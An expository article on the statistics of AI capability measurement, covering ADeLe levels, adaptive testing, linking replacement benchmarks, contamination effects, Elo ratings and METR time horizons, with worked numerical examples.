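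The paper also uses a second form, p = √B × B^(−L), which places the same item half a level higher. With a base of 10, an item that 1% of people can solve is at level 2 in the first form and level 2.5 in the second. The first form applies here, except where the fitted lines below require the second.

To estimate the bases, Romero and colleagues collected items with known human success rates, leaving out any that needed a picture.

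| Source | People | Text items |
|---|---|---|
| PISA, 2009 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS, 2003 and 2011 | Pupils in their fourth and eighth years of school | 300 |
| ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests | Main sample of nearly 97,000, mostly students and about 75% in the US | 25 |
| UK Biobank, a health study | 168,415 people, from a study of those aged 40 to 69 | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench, a test of language models' reliability | 189 adults in the US and UK | 401 |

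None of these groups resembles the world's population, so Romero and colleagues used language models to convert the success rates into worldwide estimates. In one PISA problem, a man walks with a pace length of 0.80 metres, and the number of steps he takes per minute divided by his pace length in metres is 140. Pupils had to calculate his speed, and only 19% succeeded. The language model gets the problem, that percentage and a description of the pupils, and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person anywhere in the world would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and other differences.

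People "anywhere in the world" include babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this population may be easier for an AI system to beat than healthy, educated adults. They see the population mainly as a way to fix the units, after which one could place any group of people on the same scales.

### Can language models estimate how people would do?

Nobody knows how the whole world would do on these items, so Romero and colleagues tested the conversion on a smaller problem. They gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as younger people or pupils in one country, and asked them to estimate the rate in the full sample. The table compares the models' estimates with simply using the subgroup's rate. An error of 0.03 is three percentage points.

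| Test | Models' average error | Models' correlation with the true rates | Error without adjustment | Correlation without adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 0.03–0.04 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| PISA | 0.09–0.11 | 0.76–0.83 | Not reported | Not reported |
| TIMSS | 0.12–0.16 | 0.53–0.71 | 0.13 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, the models reduced the error by roughly 40% to 55%. On TIMSS, the best two were barely more accurate than no adjustment, the other three were less accurate, and all five ranked the items worse than the subgroup's own results did. The comparison is approximate because the figures without adjustment are averages over subgroups. Still, TIMSS is closer to the real problem, because the models had to generalise from one country to many. The test was also easier than predicting results for untested people, because the full sample included the subgroup.

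The models estimated success rates more accurately for some countries than others. Romero and colleagues sorted the TIMSS countries into two clusters. In one, which included the United States, England and Australia, the average correlation between estimated and true success rates was 0.59. In the other, which included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, it was 0.02. They interpret the difference as a measure of cultural distance from the models' training data and conclude that the method's unreliability isn't random. But most people live outside the English-speaking countries, so this is a serious weakness in a method for estimating how the world's population would perform.

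Romero and colleagues also compared the models' estimates for the whole world with the success rates of the people who took the tests. On TIMSS, DeepSeek-v3.1's estimates differed from the pupils' rates by 9 percentage points on average, while those from the other four models differed by 43 to 45. Some difference is expected because the pupils don't represent the world's population. But the models' estimates can't all be right, and there are no worldwide results to show which are closest.

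An error in the estimated percentage also changes the level more when fewer people can solve the item. If an estimate is off by three points, as on ICAR, an item that half of all people can solve will be estimated at 47% or 53%, which changes the level by less than 0.03 at a base of 10. If 4% can solve it, the estimate will be 1% or 7%, and the level will be 2.0 or 1.2. For an item that one person in 33,000 can solve, a three-point error is about a thousand times as large as the true percentage. Good average accuracy on school and reasoning tests is therefore very weak evidence of accuracy at the highest levels.

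### A different base for each scale

Despite these problems, the fitted bases give a reason to doubt that ADeLe's levels mean the same thing on every scale. For each scale, Romero and colleagues kept the items on which no other demand was higher, and calculated the average difficulty at each demand level. They then fitted a straight line:

0.5 − log₁₀(p) = intercept + slope × level

The 0.5 comes from the second form of the mapping. The base is 10 raised to the power of the slope, so a slope of 1 would confirm the intended base of 10. The estimated bases were about 32 for volume (how long the item takes), 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and 1.6 for comprehension. The researchers round the 1.6 to 1 in places.

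Under the simple rule p = B^(−L), about one person in 33,000 would reach level 3 for volume, and about one in 130 would reach it for knowledge. A model at level 3 on both scales would look equally strong on both in an ADeLe profile, although its result for volume would be about 250 times as rare among people.

But the simple rule leaves out the intercept, which changes the answer considerably. For volume, the slope is 1.50 and the intercept is −0.55, so at level 3 the full line gives 0.5 − log₁₀(p) = 3.95, and p is about one in 2,800. The table shows both calculations.

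| Scale | Base | Level 3 by p = B^(−L) | Level 3 by the full line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 2,800 |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 270 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 13 |

When the full line is used, including its intercept, level 3 in volume is only about ten times as rare as level 3 in knowledge. The scales still differ, but by much less than their bases alone suggest. Converting a model's ability level into a share of humanity therefore needs both the intercept and the base.

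Even one in 2,800 seems far too low for volume. A level 5 item takes a competent person at least 16 hours, and each level takes about ten times as long as the one below, so level 3 starts at around ten minutes, which many people can manage. The items probably had other demands that were just as high, and ADeLe's own ability levels have the same weakness.

Each line also passes through at most five averages. The lines explain 77% of the variation among these averages for knowledge, 65% for volume and 43% for comprehension. For social ability the line slopes the wrong way, making harder items appear easier for people, which Romero and colleagues attribute to a shortage of items at levels 3 and 4. They suggest revising the rubrics to move some volume and attention items to higher levels and some comprehension items to lower ones. That seems a reasonable use of the results, but the shares of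 the world's population are too uncertain to print in a profile.

### Models and 14-year-olds on the ADeLe scales

A separate 2026 analysis used data from Romero and colleagues but left out the conversion to the world's population, which its researchers considered too fragile. They instead compared models with the pupils aged 13 and 14 in the TIMSS countries who had taken the items. This comparison doesn't provide a universal scale, but its success rates come from real people.

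The researchers used 183 TIMSS questions, with the ADeLe ratings and international average success rate for each. Because they didn't have individual pupils' answers, they invented a pupil who solves every question that at least 20% of pupils got right and fails all the others. They reasoned that if only the best fifth of pupils can solve a question, a pupil at the bottom of that fifth can just manage it. They then calculated this pupil's ability levels with much the same curve-fitting as ADeLe uses for models. They did the same for a median pupil.

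Real pupils are less consistent and sometimes miss easy questions or solve hard ones. If their answers follow the Rasch formula and their abilities have a standard deviation of 1, a pupil with an even chance on a question that 20% get right is at about the 95th percentile, not the 80th. On those assumptions, the invented pupil is better than "top 20%" suggests, and so is a model that overtakes this pupil. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions would complicate the calculation.

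The researchers used existing ADeLe results for 21 language models and combined the 18 scales into ten groups. Each group's score was the harmonic mean of its scales, which gives more weight to low scores. For example, levels of 2 and 6 have a plain average of 4 but a harmonic mean of 3. For each group, the researchers selected the models that had matched or beaten every earlier model and fitted a straight line through those models' scores over time.

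Pupils and models could be compared in seven of the ten groups, and in all seven the leading models reached the level of the top-20% pupil between mid-2023 and mid-2024. Progress continued at a fairly steady rate, and the straight line fitted well for every group except attention. At least one model and the fitted line have since passed level 5 in all ten groups.

According to the researchers, models reached graduate-level knowledge (level 5 on most of the knowledge scales) in 2024 and 2025. Models' steady rise on the volume scale means that the length of the items they can handle has grown exponentially, which agrees with METR's findings on time horizons.

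The levels above 5 are extrapolations, so they are the least certain part of the analysis. The results don't cover vision or long computer tasks, because ADeLe's items are all text and the models took them without tools. The set of models also includes no version of Claude. Adding strong models could only raise the estimate of the best performance at a given date, so some of the true overtaking dates may be earlier.

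The pupils' and models' levels also come from different items, 183 school questions for the pupils and ADeLe's much larger and more varied set for the models. A science question in a school test may need less logic than an ADeLe item with the same science rating, and such differences affect ADeLe's ability levels. So a gap of a few tenths of a level between a pupil and a model is weak evidence that either is better. Researchers could check by giving the older models the same 183 questions, although some of those models may have seen the published questions in training.

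## Replacing test items without losing the scale

Any published question, including one from TIMSS, may end up in the training data for later models. A model that has seen the answer can get the question right without having the ability it tests. This problem, called contamination, gets worse the longer a test is public. Even secret tests become saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. Evaluators therefore have to keep replacing items, but to compare this year's models with last year's, they need a scale that stays the same when the items change.

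A saturated test can hide large differences between models. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores between 92.6% and 96.0% for six leading models on GPQA Diamond. The test has only 198 questions, so a gap of 3.4 percentage points could easily be due to chance. On Terminal-Bench Science, a newer test of scientific work on a computer, five of the same models score between 21.4% and 64.6%.

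### How FrontierMath Tier 4 wore out

Epoch AI added Tier 4 to FrontierMath in 2025 because reasoning models were catching up with the three easier tiers. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems. They typically spent weeks on a piece of research, then condensed it into a question whose answer a computer can check. The best score at launch on 11 July 2025 was about 5%, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. Epoch AI had suggested that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no model had solved before.

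The limited evidence doesn't point to contamination as the cause. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. If these had leaked into training, OpenAI's models should do better on them than on the 20 that Epoch AI withheld. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the shared problems and 55% of the withheld ones. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the shared problems and 42% of the withheld ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the check covers only one model, released before Astra.

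Part of the rise comes from a change in the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. A flawless model could have lost marks on all 19 faulty problems and scored as low as 62% on the original test. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that the update left the rankings much the same but raised scores across the board. The 5% and the 97.6% therefore come from different versions of the test, and the gap between them is not a direct measure of improvement.

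Some faults are easier to repair. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the organisation found in January 2026 that it had been grading one problem wrongly. It had kept the models' solutions, so it could regrade them without rerunning the models.

### What one answer is worth

An item tells an evaluator most about a model when the result is hard to predict. If a model is almost certain to succeed, its success is hardly news. Statisticians measure this with a quantity called information, which for the Rasch formula is

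information = p × (1 − p)

where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. The formula follows from two facts. A small rise in ability raises the chance of success by p(1 − p) times that rise, so p(1 − p) is the signal. The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer, which is the noise, is also p(1 − p). Information is the square of the signal divided by the noise, and [p(1 − p)]² / p(1 − p) simplifies to p(1 − p).

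At a 50% chance of success, an item has 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 units of information. At 99% or 1%, it has 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so one item at 50% provides as much information as about 25 items at either extreme.

Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. A hundred items that a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly give a total of 25 and a standard error of 0.2, while a hundred items with a 99% chance give a total of 0.99 and a standard error of 1.0.

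The formula shows that Tier 4 was at its best only briefly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the score for GPT-5 Pro, and the other scores come from the sources above. The table leaves out the two problems Epoch AI has made public and treats the rest as equally difficult, which is only roughly right.

| Model | Score | Problems | Total information | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
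| Best at launch | About 5% | 48 | 2.3 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 48 | 5.3 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 48 | 11.3 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 41 | 5.8 | 0.42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 41 | 1.0 | 1.01 |

Astra's score corresponds to 40 right answers out of 41. The test shows that Astra is very good at such problems, but it measures Astra's ability less precisely than it measured the weak models' ability at launch.

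### Adaptive testing

Since the most informative items are different for a weak model and a strong one, there is no reason to give both the same test. In adaptive testing, which many exams for people already use, a computer chooses each item in light of the answers so far. It needs a bank of items whose difficulties are already known, and then repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the model's ability.
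2. Choose the unused item that gives the most information at that ability.
3. Record the answer and update the estimate.
4. Stop if the standard error is small enough, and otherwise return to step 2.

Suppose an evaluator knows only that abilities in a group of models average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The starting estimate for a new model is 0, so the computer picks an item with a difficulty of 0. The table shows how the estimate might change over three items.

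| Item | Difficulty | Answer | New estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | Right | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Second | 0.40 | Right | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Third | 0.74 | Wrong | 0.45 | 0.76 |

Each item's difficulty equals the current estimate of the model's ability, so the model should have a 50% chance of success. At that success rate, the standard error falls to 0.3 after about 40 items. It would take about 110 items if the model had a 90% chance on each, and about 1,000 at 99%.

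When items also differ in discrimination (the slope of the curve), an item's information is its slope squared times p(1 − p). An item with twice the slope provides four times as much information at its peak, but over a narrower range of abilities.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this method to language models. They estimated the difficulty and slope of every item in six benchmarks from the answers of 102 models, then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points during training. A good test of an ability should predict how a model ranks on a different benchmark of the same ability, so they measured how far the predicted ranks were from the true ones.

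| Items used | Random items, plain average | Random items, ability estimate | Adaptive items, ability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Fifty adaptive items predicted ranks slightly better than the plain average of 500 random ones. On MMLU alone, the adaptive test beat random samples 50 times as large. At every test length, most of the improvement over averaging scores on random items came from estimating ability. With 500 items, adaptive selection barely improved rank predictions further, but scores fluctuated about half as much from one point in training to the next as they did with random items under either scoring method.

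Hofmann and colleagues ran one test until the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. This took about 20 items early in the model's training and more than 80 midway through. A fixed length would have wasted items early in training or given too little precision midway through.

Adaptive tests also avoid most faulty items. When the answer key is wrong, strong models fail the item as often as weak ones, so it usually has a low slope and is rarely selected. Random selections of 100 MMLU items contained an average of 0.75 mislabelled items, compared with 0.01 for adaptive selections.

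*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) estimated the savings on 22 datasets. To reach a reliability of 0.95, adaptive tests needed 53% fewer questions than random ones on average, and up to 86% fewer. These estimates are probably optimistic, because the test-takers were 200 simulated models that answered exactly as the Rasch formula predicts. The savings also depended on the size of the question bank. On AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, 31 questions were enough when the computer could choose from more than 5,000, but not when the bank was much smaller.

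An adaptive test can delay saturation. Late in one model's training, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, had stopped rising clearly, while its ability estimate from adaptive items was still going up. But the method can't measure models far more capable than the 102 used to build its item bank. If none of those models solved an item, the evaluator knows only that it is very hard. Hofmann and colleagues point out that a better model would soon be given these unsolved items, which the test would treat as equally difficult. Evaluators then have to re-estimate the items' difficulties with newer models, and eventually write harder items.

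### Choosing a small subset in advance

Both studies needed answers from many models before the adaptive test could start. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) uses the items' content instead. GPT-4o rates each item on 16 of ADeLe's demand scales. A program then groups items with similar ratings, picks one item from each group, and weights the model's result on that item by the size of the group, so an item from a group containing 5% of the benchmark counts for 5% of the predicted score. The final prediction also uses curves, similar to ADeLe's, that show how the model's success falls as each demand rises.

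Bean and colleagues tested the method on a leaderboard with 28,659 items and compared it with random selection and with gp-IRT, a method based on item response theory that uses the past results of 300 models. They measured the difference, in percentage points, between the predicted score and the score on the full leaderboard.

| Share of items | Approximate number | Random | gp-IRT | Scales++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
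| 0.25% | 72 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.5% | 143 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 287 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 2% | 573 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Scales++ improved on random selection by one point with 72 items but had no advantage with 573. Rating each item took 16 calls to GPT-4o, or about 460,000 in total, as many as running 16 models on the whole leaderboard. A cheaper version trains a small network to predict the ratings, and its errors are similar. For most evaluators who can run a few hundred items, a random sample is probably good enough.

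The method is more attractive for a new benchmark that few models have taken. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard questions, Bean and colleagues reduced the error of a 1% sample from 5.3 to 3.5 points, though they tested only six models. But the method aims to reproduce the full benchmark's score, so if that benchmark is saturated, even an accurate prediction is no more useful than the score itself.

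### Linking a new test to the old scale

When evaluators replace a test, they need to know how much harder or easier the new one is. They can estimate this by linking the tests, which means placing their results on one scale. Linking requires either test-takers who took both tests or items that appear in both.

Suppose Model F scores 90% on the old test and 50% on the new one. Treating each whole test as a single Rasch item, we can convert the scores to log-odds:

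old test: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.2

new test: ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0

Model F's capability is 2.2 units above the old test's difficulty and equal to the new test's, so the new test is 2.2 units harder. If we set the old test's difficulty at 0, the new test and Model F are both at 2.2.

Model G takes only the new test and scores 73%. The log-odds are ln(0.73 / 0.27) = 1.0, so Model G is 1.0 above the new test's difficulty, at 3.2 on the old scale. We would therefore expect it to score about 96% on the old test.

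This assumes that the two tests discriminate equally well. If the new test's slope is twice as steep, a score of 73% requires an ability only half a unit above the test's difficulty, which puts Model G at 2.7. Model F's score can't show which slope is right, because a score of 50% means that ability equals difficulty whatever the slope. Another shared model's score can show this. For example, a model that scored 70% on the old test should score about 21% on the new test if the slopes are equal, but only 6% if the new slope is twice as steep. The ECI in effect makes this kind of comparison with many shared models and estimates a slope for each benchmark.

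Even with the right slopes, a link introduces error. If the old test has 100 items and the new one has 40, the standard errors of Model F's two positions are 0.33 and 0.32, and the standard error of the link is √(0.33² + 0.32²), or 0.46. Every model placed through that link shares the error. After four such links in a row, the standard error doubles to 0.92. Using several shared models at each link reduces it.

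The link also fails if the tests overlap too little in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a harder test, made up of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved in August 2026. Models must write proofs that a computer can check. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

Only Astra could link the Erdős test to Tier 4, since a score of 0% has no finite log-odds. Astra got 40 out of 41 right on Tier 4 and two out of 68 on the Erdős test, so the Erdős test appears to be 7.2 log-odds units harder, with a standard error of about 1.2. One more mistake on Tier 4 would have lowered the estimate to 6.5. Evaluators would need items of intermediate difficulty to link the tests properly.

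The two tests may not measure the same ability either. A model that solves an Erdős problem must also write the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. For another Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model solved, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. A low score could mean the mathematics was too hard or the Lean proof was too long to write.

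Other replacements have a similar difficulty. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that tests can no longer combine text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading and an expert advantage over AI, and suggests giving up at least one of these. For example, Epoch AI's staff asked models at which step of an IKEA manual each labelled part was first needed, and the best model scored about 40%. This is a good test, but if it replaced a text-based reasoning test, the reasoning score would partly become a vision score, even though a formula could still link it to the old scale.

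### When the shared models have seen the answers

Contamination can bias a link as well as a score. ExploitBench asks models to turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the older vulnerabilities might have been in models' training data, so it built a second version using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on the original and 5.5% on the new version, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and 39.0%.

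When GPT-5.6 Sol is used to link the two versions, the new one comes out 4.1 units harder and Astra is placed at 3.7 on the original scale. But if Sol had remembered some of the original answers and would otherwise have scored 50% on that version, the new version would be 2.8 units harder and Astra would be at 2.4. The leaked answers would have raised Astra's position by 1.3 units, even though Astra was scored only on the new items.

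Links through shared items have the same weakness. If an evaluator keeps 20 old questions in each new test and those questions leak, newer models will do better on them and appear more able, and the new questions they fail will appear harder than they are. International school surveys also reuse items but keep them secret between rounds. For AI, the evaluator should also check whether any shared items are becoming easier more quickly than the others, and drop those that are.

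Epoch AI plans a different correction for the Erdős problems, whose solutions will become public as people and models find them. It can leave out any problem that someone solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. This removes the leaked problems but shortens the test, and the problems that remain will tend to be the hardest.

A link can also keep models in the right order while shifting all their estimated abilities up or down. Truong and colleagues trained a language model to write new questions of a chosen difficulty, and another program to predict a question's difficulty from its text. To test the new questions, they gave 2,000 of them, along with the original AIR-Bench questions, to 35 models. They used 27 of the models to estimate the difficulties of all the questions together. For those 27, abilities estimated with and without the new questions correlated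 at 0.96. For the other eight, abilities estimated separately from the old and new questions correlated at 0.81. These results suggest that the order largely survived, but the correlations would be just as high if every new estimate were one unit too large.

### How schools join year groups

Schools face the same problem when they want to follow a child's progress over several years. A test for 14-year-olds is too hard for nine-year-olds, and teachers would learn little from their results. Test designers therefore give neighbouring year groups some of the same items, which links year 4 to year 5, year 5 to year 6, and so on. This method, called vertical scaling, puts pupils on a single scale even when they have no items in common.

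The results depend on the scaling method. By the 1980s, American researchers had found that an older technique devised by Louis Thurstone usually showed pupils' scores spreading further apart with age. Scales based on item response theory often showed the spread shrinking. Average growth from year to year can also vary with the model, the shared items and whether the designers link the years one at a time or all together, so two school districts could report different growth from much the same answers.

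The slopes alone can make this much difference. Suppose each of three generations of AI models starts at 50% on the current test, and the next generation scores 73% on the same test before a harder one replaces it.

| Slopes of the three tests | Gain in each generation | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | Steady |
| 1, 2, 4 | 1.0, 0.5, 0.25 | Slowing |
| 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.0, 2.0, 4.0 | Accelerating |

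The percentages are the same in all three rows. An evaluator who wrongly assumed equal slopes would report steady progress in each case. To estimate the slopes, evaluators need several models at different levels on every test, including older models that nobody is keen to pay to run. (Whether one unit means the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale is a further question.)

### Repeating the work for every domain

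A profile with ten domains needs ten scales, whereas an aggregate score needs only one. For each scale, the evaluator has to build a bank of items, estimate their difficulties and slopes, watch for leaks and saturation, and link every replacement test to its predecessor. Linking two mathematics tests doesn't show how much harder a new vision test is than the one it replaces.

There is little data for this. The published version of the ECI averaged only 7.4 scores per model. Spread evenly over ten domains, that is less than one score per model in each domain, and a model needs at least two scores in a domain to serve as a link there. In practice the scores are concentrated in popular subjects such as mathematics and coding, so a few domains have enough links and others have almost none.

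Epoch AI gives a model a separate index value for a domain only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that domain. Some models have a general index value but too few such scores for a domain value. The strongest models can fall short because they score above 95% on some benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 97.6% on Tier 4 and 3% on the Erdős problems would not count towards the two. Lee nevertheless reports a mathematics index of 170 for Astra, presumably because it scores within the range on enough other benchmarks.

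One way to save data is to borrow difficulties from a general scale, as Epoch AI does for mathematics and software engineering. Its cybersecurity index also adds benchmarks from outside the general index. Borrowing works best when a domain closely follows general capability, which is also when a separate score is least useful.

The two studies of adaptive testing give some support to keeping scales separate. Hofmann and colleagues got better results with a separate scale for each benchmark than with one scale for all six or with a multidimensional model. Truong and colleagues predicted answers somewhat better when they estimated a separate ability for each model on each dataset (AUROC of 0.87 instead of 0.83). Both studies had far more data than most profiles would, because they used answers to individual items and not just benchmark totals.

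An evaluator must also decide whether to revise old scores when new data arrive. Epoch AI re-estimates everything, so a model's index value can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. In a domain with few links, one new benchmark could cause a larger shift. Fixing the old difficulties keeps published scores stable but preserves any mistakes in those difficulties. A reasonable compromise is to fix them for a stated period, then publish a new version of the scale with both old and new values for the same models.

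ADeLe avoids some of this work because a rater uses a rubric to assign a new item's demand levels before any model takes it. But the scale then depends on the rater. When developers retire the model that rated the original items, its replacement should rate a sample of the same items on every scale. If the new rater rated science items half a level higher on average, a model tested on items with the new ratings would score half a level higher in science without knowing any more science.

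## Measuring above the best humans

Percentiles can't separate models that all outscore the best person in the sample. A formula can extend the scale, but it soon reaches scores that no living person would be expected to get. On the Wechsler scale, an IQ of 200 is 6.7 standard deviations above the mean, and if scores follow a normal distribution, about one person in 76 billion would reach it. Romero and colleagues' levels have the same problem. With a base of 10, level 10 means one person in 10 billion, and fewer than 10 billion people are alive.

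Described levels don't need a comparison group, but someone has to write the items and mark the answers, which gets harder when models outperform the examiners. Once models are more accurate than the answer key, the better model can get the lower score. Suppose experts write a key for 100 questions and get five answers wrong. A model that gives the same five wrong answers and gets the rest right scores 100%, while a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%.

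Even with a perfect answer key, a test can't set an upper limit on a model's ability once the model passes every item. Suppose a model solves all 40 items in a test, each with a difficulty of 5. Under the Rasch formula, the higher the ability, the better it fits this result, so the best estimate is infinite. The evaluator can still work out a lower limit. A model with less than a 92.8% chance on each item would get all 40 right less than 5% of the time, and a 92.8% chance corresponds to an ability of 7.6. The model's ability is therefore probably above 7.6, but the result is consistent with 8 or 80. Any upper limit has to come from an assumption, as it does for the models that have passed ADeLe's top level.

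Evaluators who want to measure above the best humans need an anchor other than human scores to give the upper part of the scale meaning. They have tried contests between models, the time people need to complete tasks, and problems nobody has solved.

### Contests between models

Chess programs overtook the best human players about 20 years ago, and it is still possible to say which program is stronger. The usual method is the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. It gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference:

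expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 points means 100 to 1. After each game, the player's rating changes:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K controls how fast ratings change. If K is 20, a player who beats someone rated 200 points higher gains 15 points, because their expected score was 0.24.

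The Elo formula is the Rasch formula in different units (one Rasch unit is about 174 Elo points), with an opponent in place of the test item. Nobody has to write harder items, because each new program is a harder opponent for the others.

The highest human chess rating is Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882, while the strongest programs are rated around 3600 on computer lists. If human and computer ratings shared a scale, the odds against Carlsen would be roughly 60 to 1. But programs and leading players rarely meet in rated games, so there are few results for comparing the two sets of ratings.

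As chess programs improved, they began to draw more often. From the normal starting position, the best ones now draw nearly every game against each other. Suppose one program wins two games out of 100 and draws the other 98. It scores 51%, a lead of only 7 Elo points. Tournament organisers reduce the number of draws by starting games from unbalanced positions, and they let each program play both sides. If the same program then wins 30 games, draws 60 and loses 10, it scores 60%, a lead of 70 points. The programs haven't changed, so a gap in Elo points has a definite meaning only for a particular kind of contest.

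Ratings also represent strength as a single number. If A beats B in three-quarters of their games, B beats C equally often, and C beats A equally often, all three end up with equal ratings, so the formula wrongly predicts even matches.

Contests suit domains where the aim is to outdo an opponent, such as games, negotiation, and attack and defence in cybersecurity. In most other work the size of the win matters too. If one model's diagnoses are slightly better than another's in 99 cases out of 100, the first model leads by about 800 Elo points, even if both models' diagnoses would lead to the same treatment for every patient. For open-ended answers, Chatbot Arena decides results by people's votes, so its ratings can rise above the human range only while voters can tell which answer is better.

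### Human working time

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. This works even if no one is better than the model, as long as the people being timed can eventually finish the task. Since tasks can take weeks or months, the scale leaves plenty of room to measure more capable models.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR gives a model many tasks with known human times and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

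log-odds of success = slope × (log₂(horizon) − log₂(human time))

Using log₂ means that the formula counts doublings. A task of twice the length is one step harder, whether it takes two minutes or two days. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average slope on the original tasks was about 0.6. With that slope, a model with a horizon of two hours has these chances of success:

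| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 99% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The first row helps explain why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require a great many very short tasks with reliable human times, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours, as people often assume. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people therefore leaves out much of what makes it hard for a particular model.

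The human times come mostly from paid professionals averaging about five years' experience. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs 30 minutes and another needs 120, the task counts as an hour. The testers don't know the project beforehand, which makes them slower than someone who does the work every day. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts about four human attempts per task in the 228-task version of the suite. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure instead.

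If errors changed all these times by the same proportion, the horizons would change but the time they take to double would not. For example, if every tester had been twice as fast, every horizon would be half as long. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, found a similar pattern in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler couldn't test what would happen if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger testers, which could also change the doubling time.

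The larger problem is at the top of the scale, where tasks are scarce. In January, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, warns against taking the 12 hours literally. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

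The range is wide because the estimate depends on the slope of the curve. Suppose every task in a suite takes people ten minutes.

| Slope | Horizon of a model that solves 50% | Horizon of a model that solves 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 minutes | 27 hours |
| 0.6 | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| 0.8 | 10 minutes | 2 hours |

The slope of the fitted curve has no effect on the weaker model's estimated horizon but almost entirely determines the stronger model's. It can also make the estimate fall when a model does better. For example, changing Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its estimated horizon by about a quarter, because the curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

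Human time works well as a measure for tasks that people do in steps that build on each other, such as debugging a large program. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Human time works less well for other abilities. A person recognises a face in less than a second, however hard it is for a machine, and more time doesn't help someone recall a fact they don't know. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, human time was only weakly related to whether models succeeded. Human time also can't measure a task that no person could finish in any amount of time.

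### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the newest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and say that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Their update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work.

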